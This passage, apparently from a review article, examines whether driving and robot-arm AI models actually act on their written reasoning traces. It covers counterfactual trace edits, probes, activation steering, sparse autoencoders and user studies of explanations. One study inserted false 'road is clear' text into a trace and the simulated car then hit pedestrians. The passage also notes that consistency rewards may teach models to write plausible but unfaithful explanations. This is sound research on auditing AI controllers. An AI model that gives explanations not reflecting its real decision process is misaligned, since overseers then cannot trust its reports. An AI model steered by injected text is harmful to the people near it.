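The x in the second formula is the bypass. In a simplified example, a car brakes at 0.9 times the rate its images indicate plus 0.1 times the rate its reasoning trace indicates. When a pedestrian steps out, both rates are 4 m/s², so the car brakes at 4 m/s². The trace mentions the pedestrian and the braking, so it looks like a good explanation. But if someone replaces the trace with "The road is clear", the car still brakes at 3.6 m/s². Real models have no fixed shares like these, but experimenters can change the trace or the images and measure how much the movement changes.

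Models connect text to movement in different ways. AutoVLA, a driving model, writes its reasoning trace and its action tokens as one sequence. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a separate decoder computes the car's path from the network's internal record of the images and the sentence. ORION, another driving model, answers three rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives only a compressed summary of the answers. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, writes a new trace for every ten steps of movement.

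The second step needs the images because the text lacks detail. For example, "nudge left" doesn't specify how far to move or when. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for control because one reasoning step can cover many successive chunks of movement. It is therefore reasonable to expect a trace to determine the decisions it states, such as whether the car yields, while the images supply the geometry.

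### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. The 28% gain that embodied chain-of-thought brought to OpenVLA is evidence only that the reasoning was functional, because training on reasoning could improve how a network represents the scene even if the text it later generates doesn't affect its actions.

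The researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes to find out whether better driving comes with better reasoning. One version had learned from demonstrations, and the other had received further training with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each trace fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

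The second version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its trace was better than the first version's. But it also improved when the two traces were of similar quality and neither fitted the scene, and when the first version's trace was better. This suggests that better driving is poor evidence of better reasoning. These results don't show that the text had no effect, because the researchers didn't edit the text and each group contained few of the 200 scenes.

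Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistent traces. They divided each trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. The critic checks five links: images to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to path, and justification to path. If the decision is to yield to a cyclist but the path speeds up, the link from decision to path fails.

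The critic learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model that agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The researchers used the critic's scores as part of the reward for training a driving planner. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of this planner's outputs were consistent overall, compared with 57% for a planner rewarded by a model that compared its reasoning with an expert's, and 43% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The planner trained with the critic had a path error about 4% larger than that of the planner rewarded only for accurate paths.

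These gains of 4 and 18 percentage points are hard to interpret because Gemini also judged the final results, and a planner trained on a critic that imitates Gemini should do well when Gemini scores it. The researchers also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. They report that their planner gave a suitable response with matching reasoning 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5, or in about five scenes compared with three.

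Even a perfect critic couldn't certify a trace as faithful. Under a strict definition, a trace is faithful if each stage of the reasoning produced the next and the last stage produced the path. All five links would then have to be consistent, so an inconsistent trace fails the definition. But consistency doesn't prove faithfulness. In the braking example, the text and the braking agreed perfectly, although the text contributed only a tenth. Foutter and colleagues make the same point about their method. To learn more, researchers have to intervene on the text, the images or [the network's internal activity](#).

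### Editing the text while the scene stays the same

At KAIST, a South Korean university, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the reasoning traces of four driving models (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). They used 799 scenes from one driving dataset and 349 events from another. Each time, the model wrote its trace, the researchers changed the text, and the model computed a new path from the changed text and the original images.

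They made five kinds of edit. Two removed the trace, either by deleting it or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision. A language model rewrote it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), a fixed template negated it, or a decision from another scene replaced it.

A network may react to any new wording, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

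Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the path from the original trace. Suppose a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, so Δ is 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5 that distance was 3.28 metres, so a Δ of 0.6 metres would be 18% of the effect of removing the images.

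The table gives the measured effects on this scale. AutoVLA's results are from the first dataset. A negative number means the edit had less effect than a paraphrase.

| Edit to the trace | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 19% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Rewrite the decision | 8% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
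| Insert another scene's decision | 1% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some normal-looking text, but its content mattered much less. AutoVLA showed broadly the same pattern on the second dataset. Alpamayo-R1, the older Alpamayo model, responded strongly to only one of the three changes of decision, while Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three.

Alpamayo-1.5 also drove about the same without a reasoning trace as with a paraphrased one. So a wrong trace could change its path, but the model didn't need a correct one to produce its usual path. Removing one of two sufficient inputs may change nothing, as with the car that could brake based on either its camera or its lidar and radar.

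Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, but this depends partly on the comparison used. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, whereas a car that fully followed a switch from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move only a metre or two. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. The distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text described.

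### Does the path move the way the text says?

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) did measure the direction of causation. They ran three of the same models in a driving simulator and replaced the models' reasoning traces on empty roads. As a check, they reinserted each model's own trace using the same procedure, and the predicted path stayed exactly the same.

Inserting text about a pedestrian into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning trace shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres. Text about a car shortened the distance by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The changes added up when the researchers kept inserting the text as the car drove. After 5.9 seconds, the text about an imaginary vehicle had left the car 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

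ORION's planned path also changed with its reasoning text, but the meaning of the text didn't seem to matter. A trace that had accompanied braking in an earlier run shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres. An experimenter who tested only the coherent trace could easily have concluded that ORION was acting on its stated reasons.

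The researchers also inserted text telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear when there was an obstacle ahead. The car always stopped without this text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. So the images could override the text, but they did so reliably only for the most visible obstacle.

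Alpamayo learned from real roads, and the simulator's images look different, which probably made the model rely more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes for Alpamayo as upper bounds. ORION's training data came from this simulator, so unfamiliar images can't explain its response to shuffled words.

### Removing the object from the images

If a model cites a stopped truck in its trace as the reason for a nudge to the right, removing the truck should eliminate the nudge. Manalu and colleagues tested this by erasing objects named as relevant in the traces, along with their shadows and reflections. The three models in this test then wrote new traces and computed new paths from the edited images.

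None of the new traces treated the missing object as still present. This is good evidence that the object references came from the images and weren't stock phrases. But the paths didn't always match the new reasoning. In one case, the stated manoeuvre changed from a nudge right around a truck to a nudge left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same. The researchers inspected all the results by hand but didn't report how often these mismatches occurred.

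### A small nudge or a bend in the road?

Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited traces. For every scene in which the trace stated a move to the left or right, they compared the stated direction with the side on which the planned path ended.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
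| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo results look no better than a coin toss, but the endpoint may be a poor measure of a nudge. Suppose a car travels 50 metres along a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. The bend alone shifts the end of its path about 50² / (2 × 500) = 2.5 metres to the right. If the car also nudges one metre left to pass a parked van, as described in its trace, its path still ends 1.5 metres to the right, and the test would wrongly count this as a contradiction. The paper describes no correction for the shape of the road, and its printed examples for Alpamayo-1.5 are nudges. AutoVLA's seven-metre gap suggests full turns, which are easy to identify from an endpoint.

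But bends in the road can't easily explain the whole result. Left and right bends should be about equally common, so nudges of a metre each way should still leave a gap of about two metres between the medians. The gap of 0.01 metres suggests that the cars either returned to the middle of the lane before the path ended or didn't make the stated nudges. Measuring the largest sideways shift from the lane's centre would help distinguish these explanations. It would also help to change "left" to "right" in the same scene and record which way the path moves, since the bend would affect both paths equally.

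High agreement between a model's text and its actions can also be misleading. AutoVLA's paths nearly always matched its stated directions, yet changing the decision in its text had little effect on the path. The match could come from the driving instruction AutoVLA also receives, which could influence the text and the path separately. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in ORION. Its speed usually matched its text, but shuffled words worked as well as coherent ones. In both cases, checking whether the text matched the action would have favoured the models whose actions depended least on the text's meaning.

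### Robot arms

Robot arms allow cleaner tests because an experimenter can repeat the same task in a simulator and count successes. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) reports that its robot reached for the wrong place when its reasoning gave the wrong location for food. The text may have guided the arm, or a single visual mistake may have caused both errors.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of text from that of images in DeepThinkVLA. It used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot couldn't tell from the images alone which one to do. With correct instructions, the robot succeeded in 97% of attempts. When the researchers swapped object names in the instructions, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", success fell to 12%. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning trace that the model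 would have written for the correct one, success rose to 59%.

This is strong evidence that the trace can guide the arm, because it was the only input that contained the right goal. But the researchers had predicted that success would be within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, and it was 38 points below. In the opposite test, with a correct instruction and the wrong objects in the trace, success fell by 21 points. The same change lowered success by only 3 to 6 points in three other groups of tasks, where the model could also use the scene or the wider goal to work out what to do.

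Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried to correct a model's reasoning traces as it wrote them. They trained a second network to predict, from the images and the unfinished text, whether the completed trace would be correct. When the second network predicted an incorrect trace, it steered the model toward words more likely to lead to a correct one. With this steering, the share of DeepThinkVLA's traces that correctly stated whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69% to 90%, and the share that gave a suitable next action rose from 69% to 86%. Yet over 1,509 attempts, the robot's success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

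In these attempts, the gripper moved in the stated direction after only 9% of the uncorrected traces that mentioned grasping or releasing. It moved the opposite way after 15% and hardly moved after 76%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since a robot can state that it will grasp a bowl while its arm is still moving toward it. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After traces about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

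Karnik and colleagues also replaced whole traces in 100 attempts. The robot succeeded 86 times with its own traces, 89 times with correct ones, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with none. The test was too small to rule out effects of up to about ten points, including the losses of 3 to 6 points that Trinh and colleagues measured on most tasks. The text seems to affect this model's actions mainly when the images and instruction leave the goal unclear or contradict it.

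The same correction method had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5. It raised the share of traces that a language model judged correct from 76% to 90%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. A different method, picking the best of four complete traces, raised correctness to 86% but left collisions in the difficult drives unchanged. Better traces therefore don't guarantee safer driving, even in a model that responds to their meaning.

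### Reasoning that the robot never writes

Developers may drop written reasoning if robots work better without it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes ERVLA, a robot-arm model that learns from written reasoning but writes none when it runs. Some of its training examples include reasoning and others don't, and a signal indicates which kind to expect. The trained model can then output movements directly, which avoids the delay of writing and the risk that a mistake in the text will cause a wrong movement.

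ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on a benchmark with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. The researchers also compared different kinds of reasoning in a simpler design that uses the same language model but writes its movements as tokens after the reasoning. Describing movements raised this design's success rate by 4.1 points, while stating only the goal lowered it by 1.2.

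This is a very clear case of functional reasoning, but it leaves no written reasoning for an investigator to read. The investigator could turn the written reasoning on afterwards and replay the scene, but that text wouldn't have been part of the process that originally moved the robot.

Wu and colleagues replace written reasoning with lists of numbers that people can't read. The model passes these numbers to its action decoder. During training, a second copy of the model must predict the right movements from the same numbers, so they must contain information that another network can use. Compared with a leading model, the method raised average success on parts of real-robot tasks by 40% on one robot and 26% on another.

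### Can developers make traces trustworthy?

The best reason for optimism is the difference between the two Alpamayo models. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times as strong in Alpamayo-1.5 as in the older Alpamayo-R1, and the KAIST experiments also found that the newer model responded more consistently to changes of meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 had extra reinforcement learning, which Nguyen and colleagues say was meant specifically to align its text with its actions. If this training made the difference, developers can train a model to use what it writes. But the two papers disagree about whether anything else changed. Manalu and colleagues say the models differ only in this training, while Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger base model and more data.

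In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that a driving model's written reasoning is a by-product of planning and doesn't cause the plan. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained models with and without written reasoning, images and background information in text form. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images, but got worse without the background text. However, the experiments compared different training runs, so they couldn't show whether a particular finished model used its own written reasoning.

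The later experiments suggest that the hypothesis does not hold in general. It fits ORION well and AutoVLA fairly well, but Alpamayo-1.5 changed its speed in the direction the inserted text indicated, and a correct trace helped DeepThinkVLA succeed despite a wrong instruction. DeepThinkVLA's traces guided it in some tasks but made little difference in others. A developer who wants to offer traces as explanations would therefore have to test each new version of a model in the kinds of scenes where people will rely on its traces.

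Making the text more influential also makes its errors more dangerous. A false statement that the road is clear is harmless in a car that ignores its text, but it made Alpamayo-1.5 hit pedestrians. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking traces for errors before they reach the path decoder, or limiting their influence on safety-critical decisions. Limiting their influence would make traces least reliable as explanations of emergency braking, which investigators often need to explain. Rewarding consistency, as Pinocchio does, could also teach a model to write text that fits its path better without using the text more. People may also [trust a fluent explanation](#) whether or not it is faithful.

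For a single event, an investigator with the model, the recorded images and the saved trace could run a more direct test. Suppose the car braked and its trace mentioned a pedestrian. The investigator could run the model four times, with the pedestrian present or absent in the images and present or absent in the text. If the car brakes whenever the pedestrian is in the images and never otherwise, the text did not affect the braking. If it brakes only when the text mentions the pedestrian, the text made the difference. If either is enough, deleting the trace alone would have missed the text's role, because the car would still have braked in response to the images.

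## What has been found inside trained controllers?

Researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers its neurons compute, even if nobody can read its weights. Unlike the weights, activations change with every scene, so researchers can compare them for the same street with and without a pedestrian. They can also overwrite activations while the controller runs to test its internal workings directly, whether or not it produces a reasoning trace.

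### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect something they have named, such as a pedestrian. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe gives each possible answer k a score and picks the answer with the highest one:

score_k = w_k · h

The weights w_k belong to the probe, and the controller stays unchanged.

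A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the controller may not use it. Suppose a layer of a car's network has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is 1 when there is a pedestrian and 0 when there isn't. A probe that reads h₂ will be right every time. But if the rest of the network sets the braking to 4h₁ + 0h₂, the pedestrian signal has no effect on the brakes. The signal could be left over from earlier training on images.

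To find out, an experimenter can change h₂ from 1 to 0 while the car drives and check whether the braking changes. In real networks the information usually spreads over many activations, so researchers change them all at once by adding a vector v with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

This is called steering. The probe's weights are a natural choice for v because adding them raises the probe's score for that answer. Any large enough change might disturb the network, so careful researchers also try random vectors of the same size.

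### A maze solver with a movable goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned by trial and error to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the corner, they correctly predicted where the network would go in 82% of mazes. Always guessing the cheese would have been correct in 71%.

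About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese, and replaced their activations with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second result shows that the channels also carried a little information about something other than the cheese's position.

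The researchers could also redirect the network by changing one activation out of 32,768. The network then often steered towards the place in the maze that matched the edited activation instead of the real cheese. This control was partial. With one channel edited, the network moved straight towards the chosen square with an average probability of 0.65 per step, and editing all 11 channels raised this to 0.70. At 0.70 per step, the chance of following a ten-step path without a wrong move is about 3%. Moving the cheese worked better, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

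A "cheese vector" is the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it from the activations made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The vector therefore did not simply control how strongly the network pursued cheese.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that a network trained on the game by trial and error did better when it had extra time to compute before moving. This looks like planning, but complex rules of thumb could have produced the same behaviour.

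Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's activations. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Each layer had 32 activations per square, so a probe with five possible answers (four directions or never) needed only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict the moves.

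The predictions for all the squares formed a map of arrows, which usually connected the player to the boxes and the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately. In some examples, the arrows first marked a route that wouldn't work and then changed to a longer one that would. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments in which the researchers changed a plan.

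For those experiments, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

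| Layer edited | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode. Random vectors are a necessary comparison, since they succeeded in about 30% of levels in most of the tests. The edits to the box's route failed in 19% to 44% of levels, so either they were too weak or something else also affected the agent's choice.

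A map of where a robot is about to go would be very useful to an operator, but such a map is unusually easy to find in Sokoban because the network's activations have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether learned controllers plan in general.

### Fast and slow neurons in a robot arm

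Häon and colleagues, who labelled neurons in VLAs by the words they promote, also tested whether these neurons affect movement. They chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value regardless of the scene.

Researchers steered OpenVLA in simulation on ten long tasks, such as putting several objects away. The robot's hand moved 28% further on average when they steered with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The difference reached 149% in some settings, but the standardised effects ranged from slightly negative to large.

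They also tested a version of π0 on a real UR5 arm, after training it on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at various heights. Over ten runs, activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. Random neurons made little difference. The "high" neurons also made little difference, perhaps because the arm's normal path was already high.

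A similar test of speed used recordings of the real arm moving a toy seal onto a plate. The "slow" neurons shortened the movements the model proposed, while the "fast" ones again had little effect. However, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, so the test doesn't show whether a slowed robot would have finished the task. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", a difference that matters for safety. Their experiments partly explain how high or fast the arm moves, but not why it reaches for one object or drops another.

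### Instructions that a robot knows but ignores

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five VLAs, mostly in simulation, with correct, empty and altered instructions. In every model, a probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but the instruction often had little effect on what the robot did. On a set of tasks where the scene made the goal clear, OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 96% of attempts with no instruction and 100% with the correct one. π0.5, the successor to π0, still did a task in 29 of 30 attempts when the instruction told it not to.

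The same models relied on the instruction when the scene allowed several goals. Removing it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on those tasks from 98% to 12%. An auditor who tested only the first set of tasks could wrongly conclude that the model never used its instructions. SmolVLA was an exception to the pattern, because it failed every time without an instruction even on the first set.

Grant and colleagues also recorded each model's activations during one task, then wrote them back into the model while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. If the activations represented a general goal, such as picking up the soup, the robot might look for the soup in the new scene. If they represented a fixed movement, the robot would repeat that movement.

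| Model | Movements closer to the recorded task | Success at the task it was given |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

The middle column leaves out steps where the movement was about equally close to both tasks. For X-VLA, these were 60% of all steps. In GR00T and SmolVLA, the recorded activations prevented the new task but did not reliably reproduce the old one.

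The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The arm did the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. With random vectors, it did so once in 48 trials. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials and either closed its hand on empty air or picked up the wrong block. They conclude that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs often fail when an object moves by a few centimetres.

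The replay is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers in the part of π0.5 that generates movements. The network does very little computation after those layers, so one would expect the recorded activations to reproduce the recorded movement, much as replaying the motor commands would. Without the replay, the arm went to the object's new position, so the whole model responded to where the object was. The experiment shows that the last layers represent a place to move to, but not that the whole model has only memorised places. Ordinary tests of behaviour are better evidence of memorisation. In a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that Grant and colleagues cite, π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of attempts after small changes to object positions.

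They also edited the part of each model that processes images and text, at the positions the instruction normally occupies. In four of the five models, this restored the choice of the right goal without any instruction, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no names in advance, and tries to undo superposition by separating the features that share neurons. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of features z, keeps only the largest few and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from what is left:

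z = TopK(Wh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to bring the rebuilt activations ĥ close to h. In the earlier pentagon example, two numbers stored five features, and feature B was the point (0.31, 0.95). A successful autoencoder would turn this point into a list of five numbers, with 1 for B and 0 for the others. Someone would still have to name B by looking at the scenes that activate it.

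Researchers can test how much an autoencoder misses by feeding its rebuilt activations back into the robot's controller. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests in simulation. When the controller OpenVLA ran on rebuilt activations in a middle layer, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero, even though the autoencoder had captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations. In the last layer, the autoencoder captured 99.5% and the success rate fell to 35%. Another controller, π0.5, still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer tested.

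OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and these errors accumulate as the robot moves. An autoencoder can therefore capture nearly all the variance in a network's activity and still miss something the robot's behaviour depends on, which makes variance captured a poor guide to how much of that behaviour the autoencoder explains.

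### Features that change at key moments

Jin and colleagues' autoencoder for OpenVLA had 32,768 possible features per layer, too many to test one by one on a robot. To choose among them, software first reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few key moments, such as a grasp or a release. It grouped similar moments from different runs, then ranked the features by how clearly their activity changed at those moments. This saves people from labeling every feature by hand.

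The researchers then changed one feature at a time. If zᵢ is the feature's activity and dᵢ the direction in which the decoder writes it, the edit is

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and 1 leaves it unchanged. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place.

Removing a top-ranked feature from OpenVLA's last layer lowered its success rate from 68% to 49% on average, while removing a random feature made almost no difference. In the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, removing a single feature lowered the average success rate by less than three percentage points. In the part that generates movements, removing almost any high-ranked feature brought success close to zero, while removing a random feature lowered it by 1 to 23 points. The features chosen for one task affected other tasks about as much, so many of them are probably involved in computations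 that all the tasks share.

Smaller edits could change a movement without making the robot fail its task. In each of two simulated tasks, increasing one feature of π0.5 by half made the arm lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher, and all 50 attempts succeeded. But one of the two features came from a random sample, so the ranking wasn't needed to find it.

Researchers instructed π0.5, running on a real Mobile ALOHA arm, to approach either red or yellow poker chips. Suppressing selected features in the last layer left the hand further from the correct chips, while the effects in earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the edits small because strong ones could make the arm move violently and endanger people nearby. They did not reliably control which colour the arm approached, and they acknowledge that the meaning of individual features is still unclear.

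### Features with several dimensions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single number and direction. This is awkward for something like the position of a robot's hand, which takes three numbers to describe. The autoencoder tends to split such a property into many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), an October paper, instead groups the numbers into blocks that switch on and off together:

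ĥ = Σ z_g D_g

Here z_g is a short list of numbers, usually three, and D_g holds the directions for that block. The overall size of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its individual values show which variant it is. For example, one block in π0.5 responded to containers in both images and text, and different kinds of container appeared at different places within the block.

The researchers tested steering in 52 comparisons with two objects at opposite ends of a table. The instruction named one object, and the researchers edited the activations to send the arm to the other. They compared the resulting change in the first predicted movement with the change from replacing all the activations at the same place in the network.

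| What they edited | Blocks needed | Share of the full effect | Ordinary features needed | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| The image | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| The position to reach for | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

Blocks usually needed fewer edits, but when the researchers edited the image, ordinary features reproduced more of the effect. A share of 99.7% means that the edit almost fully reproduced the switch from one object to the other, not that the researchers understood 99.7% of the robot's behaviour.

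They then edited the word for the object throughout 60 complete trials. With blocks, the robot went for the other object every time and placed it in a basket in 56 trials. With ordinary features, it went for the other object in 53 trials and finished the task in 45. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether these trials used a physical arm.

The most practical experiment traced a behaviour back to its training data. The researchers found a block in π0.5 that became active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. They searched a large set of robot recordings for moments that activated it, then retrained the model without letting it learn from the actions at those moments, which removed 1.38% of the training signal.

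Researchers tested the retrained model on a real robot by closing its gripper by hand before it could grasp an object and timing how long it took to reopen. The paper's table gives an average of 12.9 seconds, compared with 3.1 for the unmodified model and 4.3 for one retrained with random moments removed. The paper's text gives 14.3 seconds compared with 1.9, apparently from fewer trials. Both sets of figures show a large delay. The retrained model succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials, so the change left the rest of the task intact. The experiment identifies recordings that taught the robot to recover from a failed grasp, but it doesn't explain how the robot does so.

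### What an auditor would still need

An auditor who removes a shadow feature from a car's controller and sees no change in braking still can't confirm that the car never brakes for the shadow of a bridge. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, which they attribute to several features carrying the same concept. The auditor would need to find every feature that carries information about shadows, and the maze study was unable to find every such feature even for the cheese in its mazes.

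A successful edit may not show how the network normally works. If adding a shadow vector makes the car brake, that pattern of activity can cause braking, but the vector may have pushed the network into a state that no real shadow would produce. The auditor would also have to show that real shadows produce the pattern, and that removing it from those scenes stops the braking. None of the four VLA studies quantifies how much of a model's behaviour its findings explain, and all four tested robot arms, mostly on short tasks. Häon and colleagues also found that a neuron's meaning can change between models and tasks, so an auditor couldn't reuse one model's labels for another without checking them.

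An investigator needs less than this. With the weights and the recorded sensor data from a crash, they could remove a suspected feature and check whether the car would still have braked. Another expert could repeat the test, so the result would be better evidence than a label on a feature.

The researchers have some good reasons to expect progress. The October team trained its autoencoders on about 52 million activations, roughly a hundred times as many as in the next largest dataset it identified. The extra data also made ordinary autoencoders more effective, so some earlier failures may have been due to too little data. Jin and colleagues expect to find more kinds of key moment by adding contact, force and the motion of objects to the path of the hand. Grant and colleagues have published their autoencoders and over 10,000 videos for others to examine, along with predictions that could prove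 their theory wrong. But testing still requires many robot runs. Grant and colleagues used more than 420,000, nearly all in simulation, and still left most of the behaviour of their six models unexplained.

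## Do explanations help operators predict and supervise a robot?

Operators have to rely on the explanation a robot displays, because they can't edit its activations or rerun its controller on altered scenes. Researchers can find out whether the explanation helps only by testing what people can do with it, and few have done so. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL).

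### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Each agent had a different reward. One earned a point for every dot it ate. Another earned points for energy pills and for the ghosts that the pills make edible. A third earned half a point for every step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for every step, so it learned to lose its lives quickly.

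The researchers showed 100 participants a moment from the game with an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, and asked which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
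| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map made with SARFA | 22.5% | 3.23 |

One easy goal raised participants' accuracy with expected rewards to 34.9%. Losing lives was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs alone. They got it right 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals.

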